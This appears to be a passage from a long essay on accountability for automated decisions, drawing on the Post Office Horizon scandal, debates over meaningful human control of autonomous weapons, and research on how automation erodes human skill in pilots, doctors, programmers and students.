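In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The computer company ICL developed it, and ICL's owner, Fujitsu, later ran it. Self-employed *subpostmasters* operated most of the branches, and the Post Office made them repay shortfalls that Horizon showed in their accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself.

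Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, called the helpline about a shortfall of around £2,000. When she followed the instructions, the shortfall doubled. The Post Office later accused her of stealing £36,000, and she pleaded guilty to false accounting so that it would drop the theft charge. In Bovens's terms, the Post Office was acting as a forum and demanding that Hamilton explain the shortfall. But she could not explain it because she had no way to examine the software.

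The people who understood Horizon best worked for Fujitsu. Its engineers kept a log of known errors, and some could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. The Post Office's investigators and lawyers told courts that the system was reliable, but they depended on Fujitsu for much of what they knew about it. A Fujitsu engineer gave expert evidence in the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who was jailed while pregnant. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had not told courts about bugs he knew of. It took years for the Post Office to disclose this advice to Misra and other convicted subpostmasters. The engineer later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

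In December 2019, after 555 claimants sued the Post Office, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry found that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The organisation nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate. The inquiry also found a real possibility that thirteen people had killed themselves as a result of what happened to them.

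A rule of evidence made it easier to prosecute subpostmasters. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors to show that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered the requirement impractical for complex systems. After that, a subpostmaster had to point to a fault before the prosecution had to prove there was none, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that might have revealed one. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption, and suggested that any new rule should exclude routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings.

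Horizon did not learn from data. Matthias believes that programmers can find and explain errors in conventional software like this, so he would not expect a responsibility gap. It still took about twenty years to establish what had happened, which suggests that the institutions mattered more than the technology. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue more generally in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that people overstate how far technical complexity prevents disclosure, and that organisations may keep systems secret to protect their own interests.

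The case gives the safeguard argument partial support. Lawyers who understood more about Horizon might have asked to see the error log before prosecuting anyone. But some people did know about the bugs, and the prosecutions continued, so understanding was not enough without a duty to tell the courts. Someone who holds the cost view could say, largely correctly, that a stricter disclosure rule and independent testing would have protected the subpostmasters even if no judge had understood the code. But error logs have to exist before anyone can disclose them, which is why Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, want software to produce and preserve evidence of how it behaved. A defendant would also still have needed an expert to read the log and say whether a bug explained her shortfall.

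### Liability without understanding

The law often makes people pay for harm they could not have understood or prevented. Under *strict liability*, a manufacturer may have to compensate people injured by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the directors knew nothing about them. A company that has to pay for its errors has a good reason to reduce them, and it can choose the cheapest method, whether that is testing, redesign or more careful reviewers.

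The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends strict liability to software. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. To make this easier, the directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence and requires them to presume a defect if it does not comply. Where technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume them if the claimant shows they are likely. The company can rebut the presumption. This is almost the reverse of the rule in the Horizon cases, because the difficulty of understanding the software now counts against the company that made it.

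This is strong evidence that victims can receive compensation without anyone understanding the decision. But the directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, not purely financial losses such as a stopped benefit or a shortfall that a subpostmaster had to repay. A company can also pay compensation without saying what went wrong. To rebut the presumption, however, it will need someone who can explain how the product behaved, so strict liability may give companies an incentive to keep such people.

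People can deserve blame for not knowing something. Zhu and colleagues note that an organisation obliged to obtain knowledge may remain responsible even if it failed to do so. The inquiry's finding that Post Office employees "should have known" expresses the same idea. This principle prevents people from escaping blame by choosing not to look, but it hardly counts against the safeguard argument, because blaming someone for not understanding assumes that they should have understood. It also doesn't justify blaming someone who took every reasonable step and still could not have known, which is the situation that worries Matthias. Even when someone is to blame, it is not always the reviewer. If one officer has to clear 300 files in a day, her ignorance is mostly the fault of whoever set the workload.

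Maximilian Kiener, in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), argues that people can voluntarily make themselves responsible for harm caused by AI, much as they can give consent just by saying so. They can take on *answerability*, before or after the harm, which gives others a right to demand an answer from them. He rejects the view that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for anything an autonomous weapon might do. The head of the benefits office could take on answerability for every decision the system makes. Then the mother would know whom to ask, which is an improvement, but the head of the office would still have to find out what happened before giving her a useful answer. If nobody could find out, the mother might get an apology and her money back, but no explanation.

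In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He thinks responsibility is a flexible set of practices, and that when one kind of response is out of place, others remain available. People can direct some of these responses at the machine, for example by correcting it or restricting what it does. So society can still act when no person is blameworthy, but correcting the software does not give a tribunal anyone to question.

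An organisation may still be able to answer for a system's overall performance without understanding each decision. Cofone and Strandburg propose that authorities look at how errors are distributed and, where the pattern is suspicious, require decision-makers to explain and justify it. If the benefits system wrongly stopped payments to seasonal workers four times as often as to other people, the head of the office could learn this from audits and would have to defend or correct it. She could do that without knowing why the system made any particular recommendation. A parliamentary committee might be satisfied with her answer, but the mother would still need someone to explain what happened with her wages in March.

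## Meaningful human control and the place of understanding in it

The benefits office needs an officer's approval to stop a payment. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it needs no further approval to attack targets, which it selects by comparing sensor readings with a stored profile. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when or where.

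Opponents of autonomous weapons doubt that a machine can tell civilians from combatants, and some think it wrong to let a machine kill however well it does so. They also fear a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. The phrase *meaningful human control* came out of this debate. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces it to the campaign group Article 36, which was using it by 2013. The group wanted people, not computers, to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so to remain morally responsible for them.

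The word "meaningful" excludes token control. In a 2015 primer, the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The weapon can't fire without this person, but he has too little information and too few options to decide anything. The factory attendant who pressed a red button could be responsible because she knew that the light meant danger. A soldier whose light means "target found" knows only that the machine has classified something as a target, not whether it is a tank or a school bus.

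### Guidance control

By 2018 many governments and scholars supported the principle but could not say precisely what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of responsibility for ordinary actions. On that account, a person is responsible for an action only if she has *guidance control* over it, which means that her decision comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons.

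A process responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would recognise a strong reason to do something else and act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, recognise that she ought to go out, and still be unable to leave the house. Her decision process does not respond to reasons well enough for her to be responsible for staying inside.

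The process is her own if she has taken responsibility for it. She has to see, on appropriate evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can meet this condition, because she knows that she chose a random method and can't blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing doesn't meet it, because the reasons he responds to are somebody else's, though he may respond to them perfectly well.

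Fischer and Ravizza were writing about processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the two conditions to processes that include a machine, and call the first *tracking* and the second *tracing*. When a commander uses an autonomous weapon, her deliberation, the software and the sensors all contribute to the attack, so the conditions apply to them as a whole.

### Tracking, and a husky in the snow

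Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define tracking using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a man watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final leaves to make coffee. While he is away, rain stops play and the BBC shows the previous year's final, which Federer won. The man returns, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. Play later resumes and Federer wins this final too. The man's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but Nozick would say he did not know it, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. In Nozick's theory, a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

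The same test applies to machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take an example from a 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a program learns to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It classifies new pictures correctly, but it does so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood on snow and the huskies did not.

| Picture | Program's answer | Result |
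|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | Wolf | Correct |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Correct |
| Husky on snow | Wolf | Wrong, because it calls a husky a wolf |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | Wrong, because it misses a wolf |

To track wolves, the program must label a wolf as a wolf when shown one. It must also be such that, across a great variety of backgrounds, it would label other wolves as wolves and would not label a husky as one. This program meets the first condition but would fail the second, and its score on a set of test pictures may not reveal the failure. If only one test picture in fifty shows a husky on snow or a wolf on grass, the program scores 98%, but it will mislabel every husky in a place where all huskies live on snow.

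The benefits software has a similar fault. Its monthly figure usually matches what a family earned that month, but not when the wages include back pay.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people behind it as well as get the facts right. If a commander would call off an attack because children were near the target, the weapon must detect children reliably and hold its fire when it detects them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to whichever human moral reasons are relevant in the circumstances. They accept that no system will do so perfectly, so someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

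The relevant reasons can belong to designers, legislators or other people further back in the chain instead of the operator. Engineers can also improve tracking by simplifying the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on roads that keep cyclists in separate lanes, and the passenger would not have to understand how the car detects cyclists.

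### Tracing, and who has to understand

A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. His responsibility *traces* back to that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's earlier choices to all the people who design and use a system. Their tracing condition requires "at least one human agent in the design history or use context" who meets both parts of the following test:

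- (a) the person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system is capable of and what effects its use could have in the world;
- (b) the person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have "legitimate moral reactions toward them" because of the system's effects and their own role.

When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven restate the condition, they add that one person must meet both parts at the same time. In one of their cases, nobody meets both. A weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that military commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders know that they are responsible, but they have had too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this leaves a responsibility gap, even though the two groups together have all the understanding the condition requires.

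This condition is stricter than Zhu and colleagues' view that a group can understand something collectively, and control may not require anything so strict. If the programmers had to explain every known limit to the commanders before a mission, and the explanations worked, the commanders would meet both parts of the test. So in practice the condition may mostly require that knowledge of a system's limits reach the person who will answer for the system. In the Horizon case, too little of Fujitsu's knowledge about bugs reached the courts.

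Requiring commanders to understand an autonomous weapon does not guarantee that they will. The lawyer Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets, because they will then launch the weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Others, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require anyone to be involved at the last moment, but they doubt that a procedure is enough. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy compared with one that a person operates, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take over its software. A general who is ordered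 to assess all of this may still be unable to do so.

### A weaker version of the safeguard argument

Tracking can hold even if the operator understands very little. Tracing requires somebody to understand the system, but that person may be a designer who has never met the operator. The account therefore supports only the claim that *somebody* must understand what a system can do and accept responsibility for it, which is weaker than what the safeguard argument claims.

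In the benefits office, one senior official could satisfy the tracing condition for all 300 recommendations a day if she knew how the software counts wages and which families' cases it was likely to get wrong, and accepted that people could rightly blame her for its mistakes. The officers could still approve files with one click, and the mother might still get no explanation for her stopped payment.

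Reviewers do have some duties on this account. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that before a flight a pilot must check, or have someone else check, that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and then finds that he can't override a collision-avoidance system, he may be responsible for the crash. If he was not at fault, an engineer or inspector may be responsible instead. Designers must not make the check unreasonably difficult. The benefits officer could reasonably be expected to find out whether the software applies her overrides and whether she can see the payslips. That might take her an afternoon when she starts the job, which is much less time than spending twenty minutes on every file.

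The words "in a position to understand" weaken the requirement further. An official who has the manual and the training to follow it is arguably in a position to understand the software even if she has never opened the manual. This could justify blaming her, but it wouldn't protect any families. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing also ensures there are people "capable and motivated to take active steps to prevent unwanted outcomes". An official would be little use for that unless she had read the manual or learned the same things another way.

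The article that proposes the tracing condition derives it from an analysis of what control and responsibility involve. It does not compare systems that meet the condition with systems that do not, so it does not show that meeting it reduces harm. A manager who holds the cost view could accept the whole analysis and reply that she wants fewer wrongly stopped payments, whether or not anyone controls the software in the philosophers' sense. She could also point out that her preferred checks can supply the understanding that tracing requires, since an official who reads a good test report learns what the system can do and where it fails.

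The husky example gives a defender of the safeguard argument a better reply. Nobody could tell from a 98% score that the program should be tested on a husky in the snow. Somebody has to suspect that the background matters, and that takes some understanding of how such programs learn or of where huskies live. But a tester can have that suspicion once, before anyone uses the program, so the example is a reason to employ testers who understand the subject, but only a weak reason to have someone study every picture.

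### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a system should follow. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) addressed this question for cars that can switch between human and automated driving. They drew on the philosophy of action to classify reasons and people by their relation to the car's behaviour. Calvert describes the result as a *proximity scale*. The scale runs from distal reasons for adopting a strategy at all, such as a society's values, to proximal reasons that bear on how the system carries the strategy out, such as those of a driver at the wheel.

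In the benefits office, the legislators' aim of supporting families in need is distal, and an officer's wish to clear her queue by five o'clock is proximal. Software that recommends a decision in one click serves the officer's wish very well but may hinder the legislators' aim. Placing the two on a scale makes it harder for the office to claim that the software is under control just because it does what its users want, though it does not settle which should prevail.

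The word "reasons" is ambiguous. *Motivating* reasons are the considerations a person actually acts on, while *normative* reasons are the ones that count for or against an action. Suppose the head of the office wants to save money by stopping payments to families who are entitled to them. If a system only has to track motivating reasons, software that stops the payments is under her meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a similar result when they say that a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is clearly guilty. On this reading, meaningful human control helps identify who is to blame but offers the victims little protection.

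If the system must track normative reasons, control is more valuable to the families. But people who disagree about whether back pay should count as March income will also disagree about whether the software is under control. Tracking normative reasons may also be of little use for assigning responsibility. Many consequentialists hold that everyone has the same basic reason, to bring about the best results. If they are right, the software's response to that reason cannot show whether the officer, the head of the office or the supplier controls it.

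Engineers also complain that the concept tells them too little about what to build. Calvert finds that interpretations have multiplied and diverged, and describes the proximity scale as still abstract. In 2024 he and his colleagues proposed a way to score how much meaningful control each person connected with an automated car can exert over it. For weapons, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini suggested if-then rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its task, and the "then" part states what kind of human control is needed. In some cases, keeping the weapon within preset limits might be enough, while in others a person would have to supervise it throughout or make every critical decision.

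### The weapons talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a common draft about *lethal autonomous weapons systems*, or LAWS.

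The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and did not use the word "meaningful". It said states should ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects "are understood", by testing the weapon in realistic simulations and by training commanders and operators. States should also provide understandable interfaces and train personnel to understand what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed these last two measures and called users' "functional understanding" a key component of meaningful human control.

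A revised draft in July 2026 included requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argued that testing, and adequate predictability and reliability, were essential to meaningful human control. Even a highly trained commander can hardly anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably.

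On 3 September, during the final week of talks, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a new draft that changed the wording on understanding. According to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said he had amended one paragraph because an understanding "is difficult to ensure". The new version would instead ensure that "it can be understood".

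The experts adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on changes that weakened it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version affirms that human control and judgment are necessary to comply with international law, but it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In den Bosch summarised the report at a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said its measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood".

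By his account, the central requirement is that understanding be possible, which is a weaker standard than the December draft's. It is close to the weaker half of the tracing condition, under which someone need only be in a position to understand the system. In den Bosch's point is reasonable, since a government can provide training and manuals more easily than it can guarantee what an officer has understood. But a government could also test its officers, and "difficult to ensure" is a poor reason for not trying. The experts also removed references to design and development. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a designer may be the only person who understands a weapon well enough to satisfy the tracing condition, so an instrument that applies only to use could miss the person whose understanding matters most.

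States also disagree about how much the agreed wording commits them to. Before the experts adopted the report, Turkey stated on record that the references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept the second point, because they think people can exercise control in advance and from a distance, but they would still ask who understood the weapon before its launch.

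The treaty's members then held a Review Conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters, that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. If the experts keep the September wording on understanding, a government could arguably comply by writing a manual that explains a weapon's limits, without showing that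 any commander has learned them.

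## How people lose skill when automation does the work

A commander or benefits officer who learns a system's limits can also forget them, especially if she rarely uses what she learned. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that kept people in practice. The safeguard argument's fourth premise, that understanding decays unless people use it, is a claim about deskilling.

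### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses the people who supervise automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable and inefficient. But engineers make mistakes too, and their mistakes can be a major cause of trouble in running the plant. They also automate only what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks. She mostly has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

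Taking over from an automated system requires physical skill and knowledge, and both decline without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. A once-skilled operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform like an inexperienced one. She will probably have to take over when something is already wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. She may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own corrections.

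Operators recall the knowledge they need more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge thought this knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and that operators who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises won't understand or remember much of it. Former manual operators watched over the automated plants of her time. She reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

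Monitoring an automated process is also hard. Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. A plant therefore needs alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check each decision as it happens, because the company installed the computer to make these decisions better and faster than a person can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

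Her short paper argues from other people's studies and does not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. Many of the difficulties she describes come from time pressure. She accepts that people can be very good at solving problems when they have time, and she recommends that a plant shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. The benefits office has days to correct a mistake, and it can keep paying the family while someone investigates, which is its equivalent of a shutdown.

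### Two hundred errors or ten

An officer who reviews 2,000 cases a year encounters 200 errors if the system is wrong in 10% of them, but only 10 if it is wrong in 0.5%. Suppose one error in twenty involves back pay. She then encounters ten back-pay errors a year with the worse system and one every two years with the better one. She learns only from errors she notices or is told about. If those make up 60% of the total, she learns from 120 errors a year with the worse system and six with the better one. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene.

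The calculation overstates the loss in one way, because an officer also practises when she reads a file that turns out to be correct. But she gets this practice only if she reads the file, and she has less reason to read it as the system improves.

The office should still use the better system, because families are much better off with it even if the officer loses most of her skill. Suppose she catches 60% of errors when she is in practice and 10% when she is not. She would miss 80 errors a year with the worse system when in practice, but only nine with the better system when out of practice.

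The loss of skill becomes serious if the system gets worse. If a faulty update raised its error rate back to 10% for a year, an officer who was out of practice would let 180 errors through, 100 more than one who had stayed in practice. Maintaining her skill therefore helps protect the office against such a failure. How much the office should do to maintain it depends on how likely the failure is and how soon the office would discover it by other means.

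### Losing track, losing a skill and never learning it

One reason people can be unready to take over is that they do not know what is happening at that moment. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this knowledge *situation awareness*. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must immediately take over from an automatic system has no time to do this.

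In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task in which an expert system could make the decisions. When the system failed, people who had relied on it fully were less aware of the situation and slower to decide than people who had done the task by hand. The experiment was too short for them to have lost any skill, and Endsley and Kiris thought they did worse mainly because they had been taking in information passively.

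An operator may also know exactly what is happening but lack the skill to deal with it, either because she has lost it or because she started the job after the automation arrived and never learned it. NASA makes a similar distinction in slides on flight crew accidents. Its example of lost awareness is Asiana Airlines flight 214, whose crew did not understand the situation until it was too late.

The distinction matters because these problems take different amounts of time to fix. A skilled officer can learn what she needs to know about a family by spending twenty minutes with its file. An officer who has forgotten how back pay works needs retraining, and one who never learned needs to be taught from the beginning by someone who understands it.

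### Pilots and the thinking behind manual flight

Pilots have used extensive automation for decades, so they are a good group for studying skill loss. In a 2014 experiment led by a NASA psychologist, sixteen working airline pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound, even though few of them practised it without any aids.

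The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. In one test, they navigated by radio beacons without the flight computer, which normally follows the route for them. All had trained in this method, but none still practised it. Seven of the sixteen misjudged the point at which to break off an approach, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but they had lost the habit of checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what had to happen next.

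The researchers also introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified them. Almost every pilot noticed something was wrong. But about a third did not compare a faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and twelve of the sixteen strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, fifteen pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Unlike the people in most experiments on automation bias, these pilots suspected a problem but often failed to work out what it was or what to do about it.

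The general lesson in NASA's slides is that well-learned hand-eye skills persist without regular practice, but cognitive skills such as recalling procedures need it. A 1971 study found the same pattern in pilots who did not fly for four months.

The 2014 experiment could not show that the pilots had lost skill, because the researchers tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that flew without automation. The pilots whose minds wandered more while they flew made more navigation errors. Perhaps they had stopped following the flight computer and lost skill as a result, or perhaps less capable pilots are more easily distracted. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments at their airline handled the faults no better than the rest, possibly because they had practised only a few familiar faults.

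Air France flight 447 had a similar airspeed fault on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals blocked the speed probes of the Airbus A330, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

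France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew never understood that the plane had stalled, although a stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning was also confusing, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response. The BEA also found that neither copilot had received high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

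Deskilling explains at most part of the crash, though people often cite the crash as an example of it. The pilots lost track of the situation within seconds and lacked a skill that nobody had taught them. More hand-flying on ordinary approaches might not have helped them at high altitude. A single accident can't show whether automation makes flying more dangerous overall, because that also depends on how many crashes automation prevented.

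### Endoscopists with and without AI

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, looking for growths that could turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as they look. One measure of their skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a common growth of this kind.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations (226 of 795) before the introduction and 22.4% (145 of 648) after it, a fall that AI may have caused.

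But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the season or a change in the mix of patients may explain some of the drop. The drop remained after they adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among the less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found practically no change between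 the first and last periods. Among the experienced doctors, the share hardly changed, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

An odds ratio compares the odds of finding a growth in two periods, and a value of 1 means no change. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian odds ratio was 0.93, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. This range is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. However, the Polish estimate also has a wide range, and the two studies counted different growths. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain because three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

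Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps people perform worse unaided while they are used to having help, and recover once they lose it. If so, officers in a benefits office that keeps its software might perform worse unaided, as the Polish doctors did, but they could regain their skill if they went back to reading files.

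Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, though the doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time. Together, the medical studies do not establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse in any lasting way. They also test whether people can spot a growth on a screen, which depends more on a trained eye than on the kind of understanding an officer needs to interpret a payslip.

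### Learning to program with an assistant

The best experimental evidence concerns skills that people never acquire. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who had programmed in Python for at least a year. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to write the complete solution. The other half had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

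The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance. This is about 15% of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin call it 17%. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, while The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives about 50% and 65%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

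The largest gap was on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). During the tasks, people without AI ran into a median of three errors and had to fix them themselves, while people with AI ran into a median of one. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned by encountering and fixing these errors. The gap is worrying for oversight, because a person who checks AI-written code mainly needs to recognise when it is wrong. But the breakdown by question type was exploratory, so it is less reliable than the overall result.

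Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to find out how people in the AI group had used the assistant, and identified six patterns.

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
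| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who used the AI to understand the library scored about as well as those who worked without the AI. Those who asked only about concepts were also nearly as quick as those who had the AI write everything. But the groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. Researchers would have to assign people to the method at random to find out whether it preserves learning.

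The trial lasted about an hour, and participants took a test immediately afterwards. They were experienced programmers who received a flat fee and had no reason to remember the library. A new employee who needed it for her job might have tried harder to learn it. But newer coding agents do more of the work without any questions from the user, and Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less from using them.

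### Better practice, worse tests

Education researchers have found a similar effect in teenagers. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI help with mathematics at a large high school in Turkey. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI.

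KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported from the working paper that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems correctly and did about as well on the test as students without AI. The hints therefore prevented the harm but did not improve learning, despite the large gain in practice. Judged by practice results alone, both tools would have seemed very successful.

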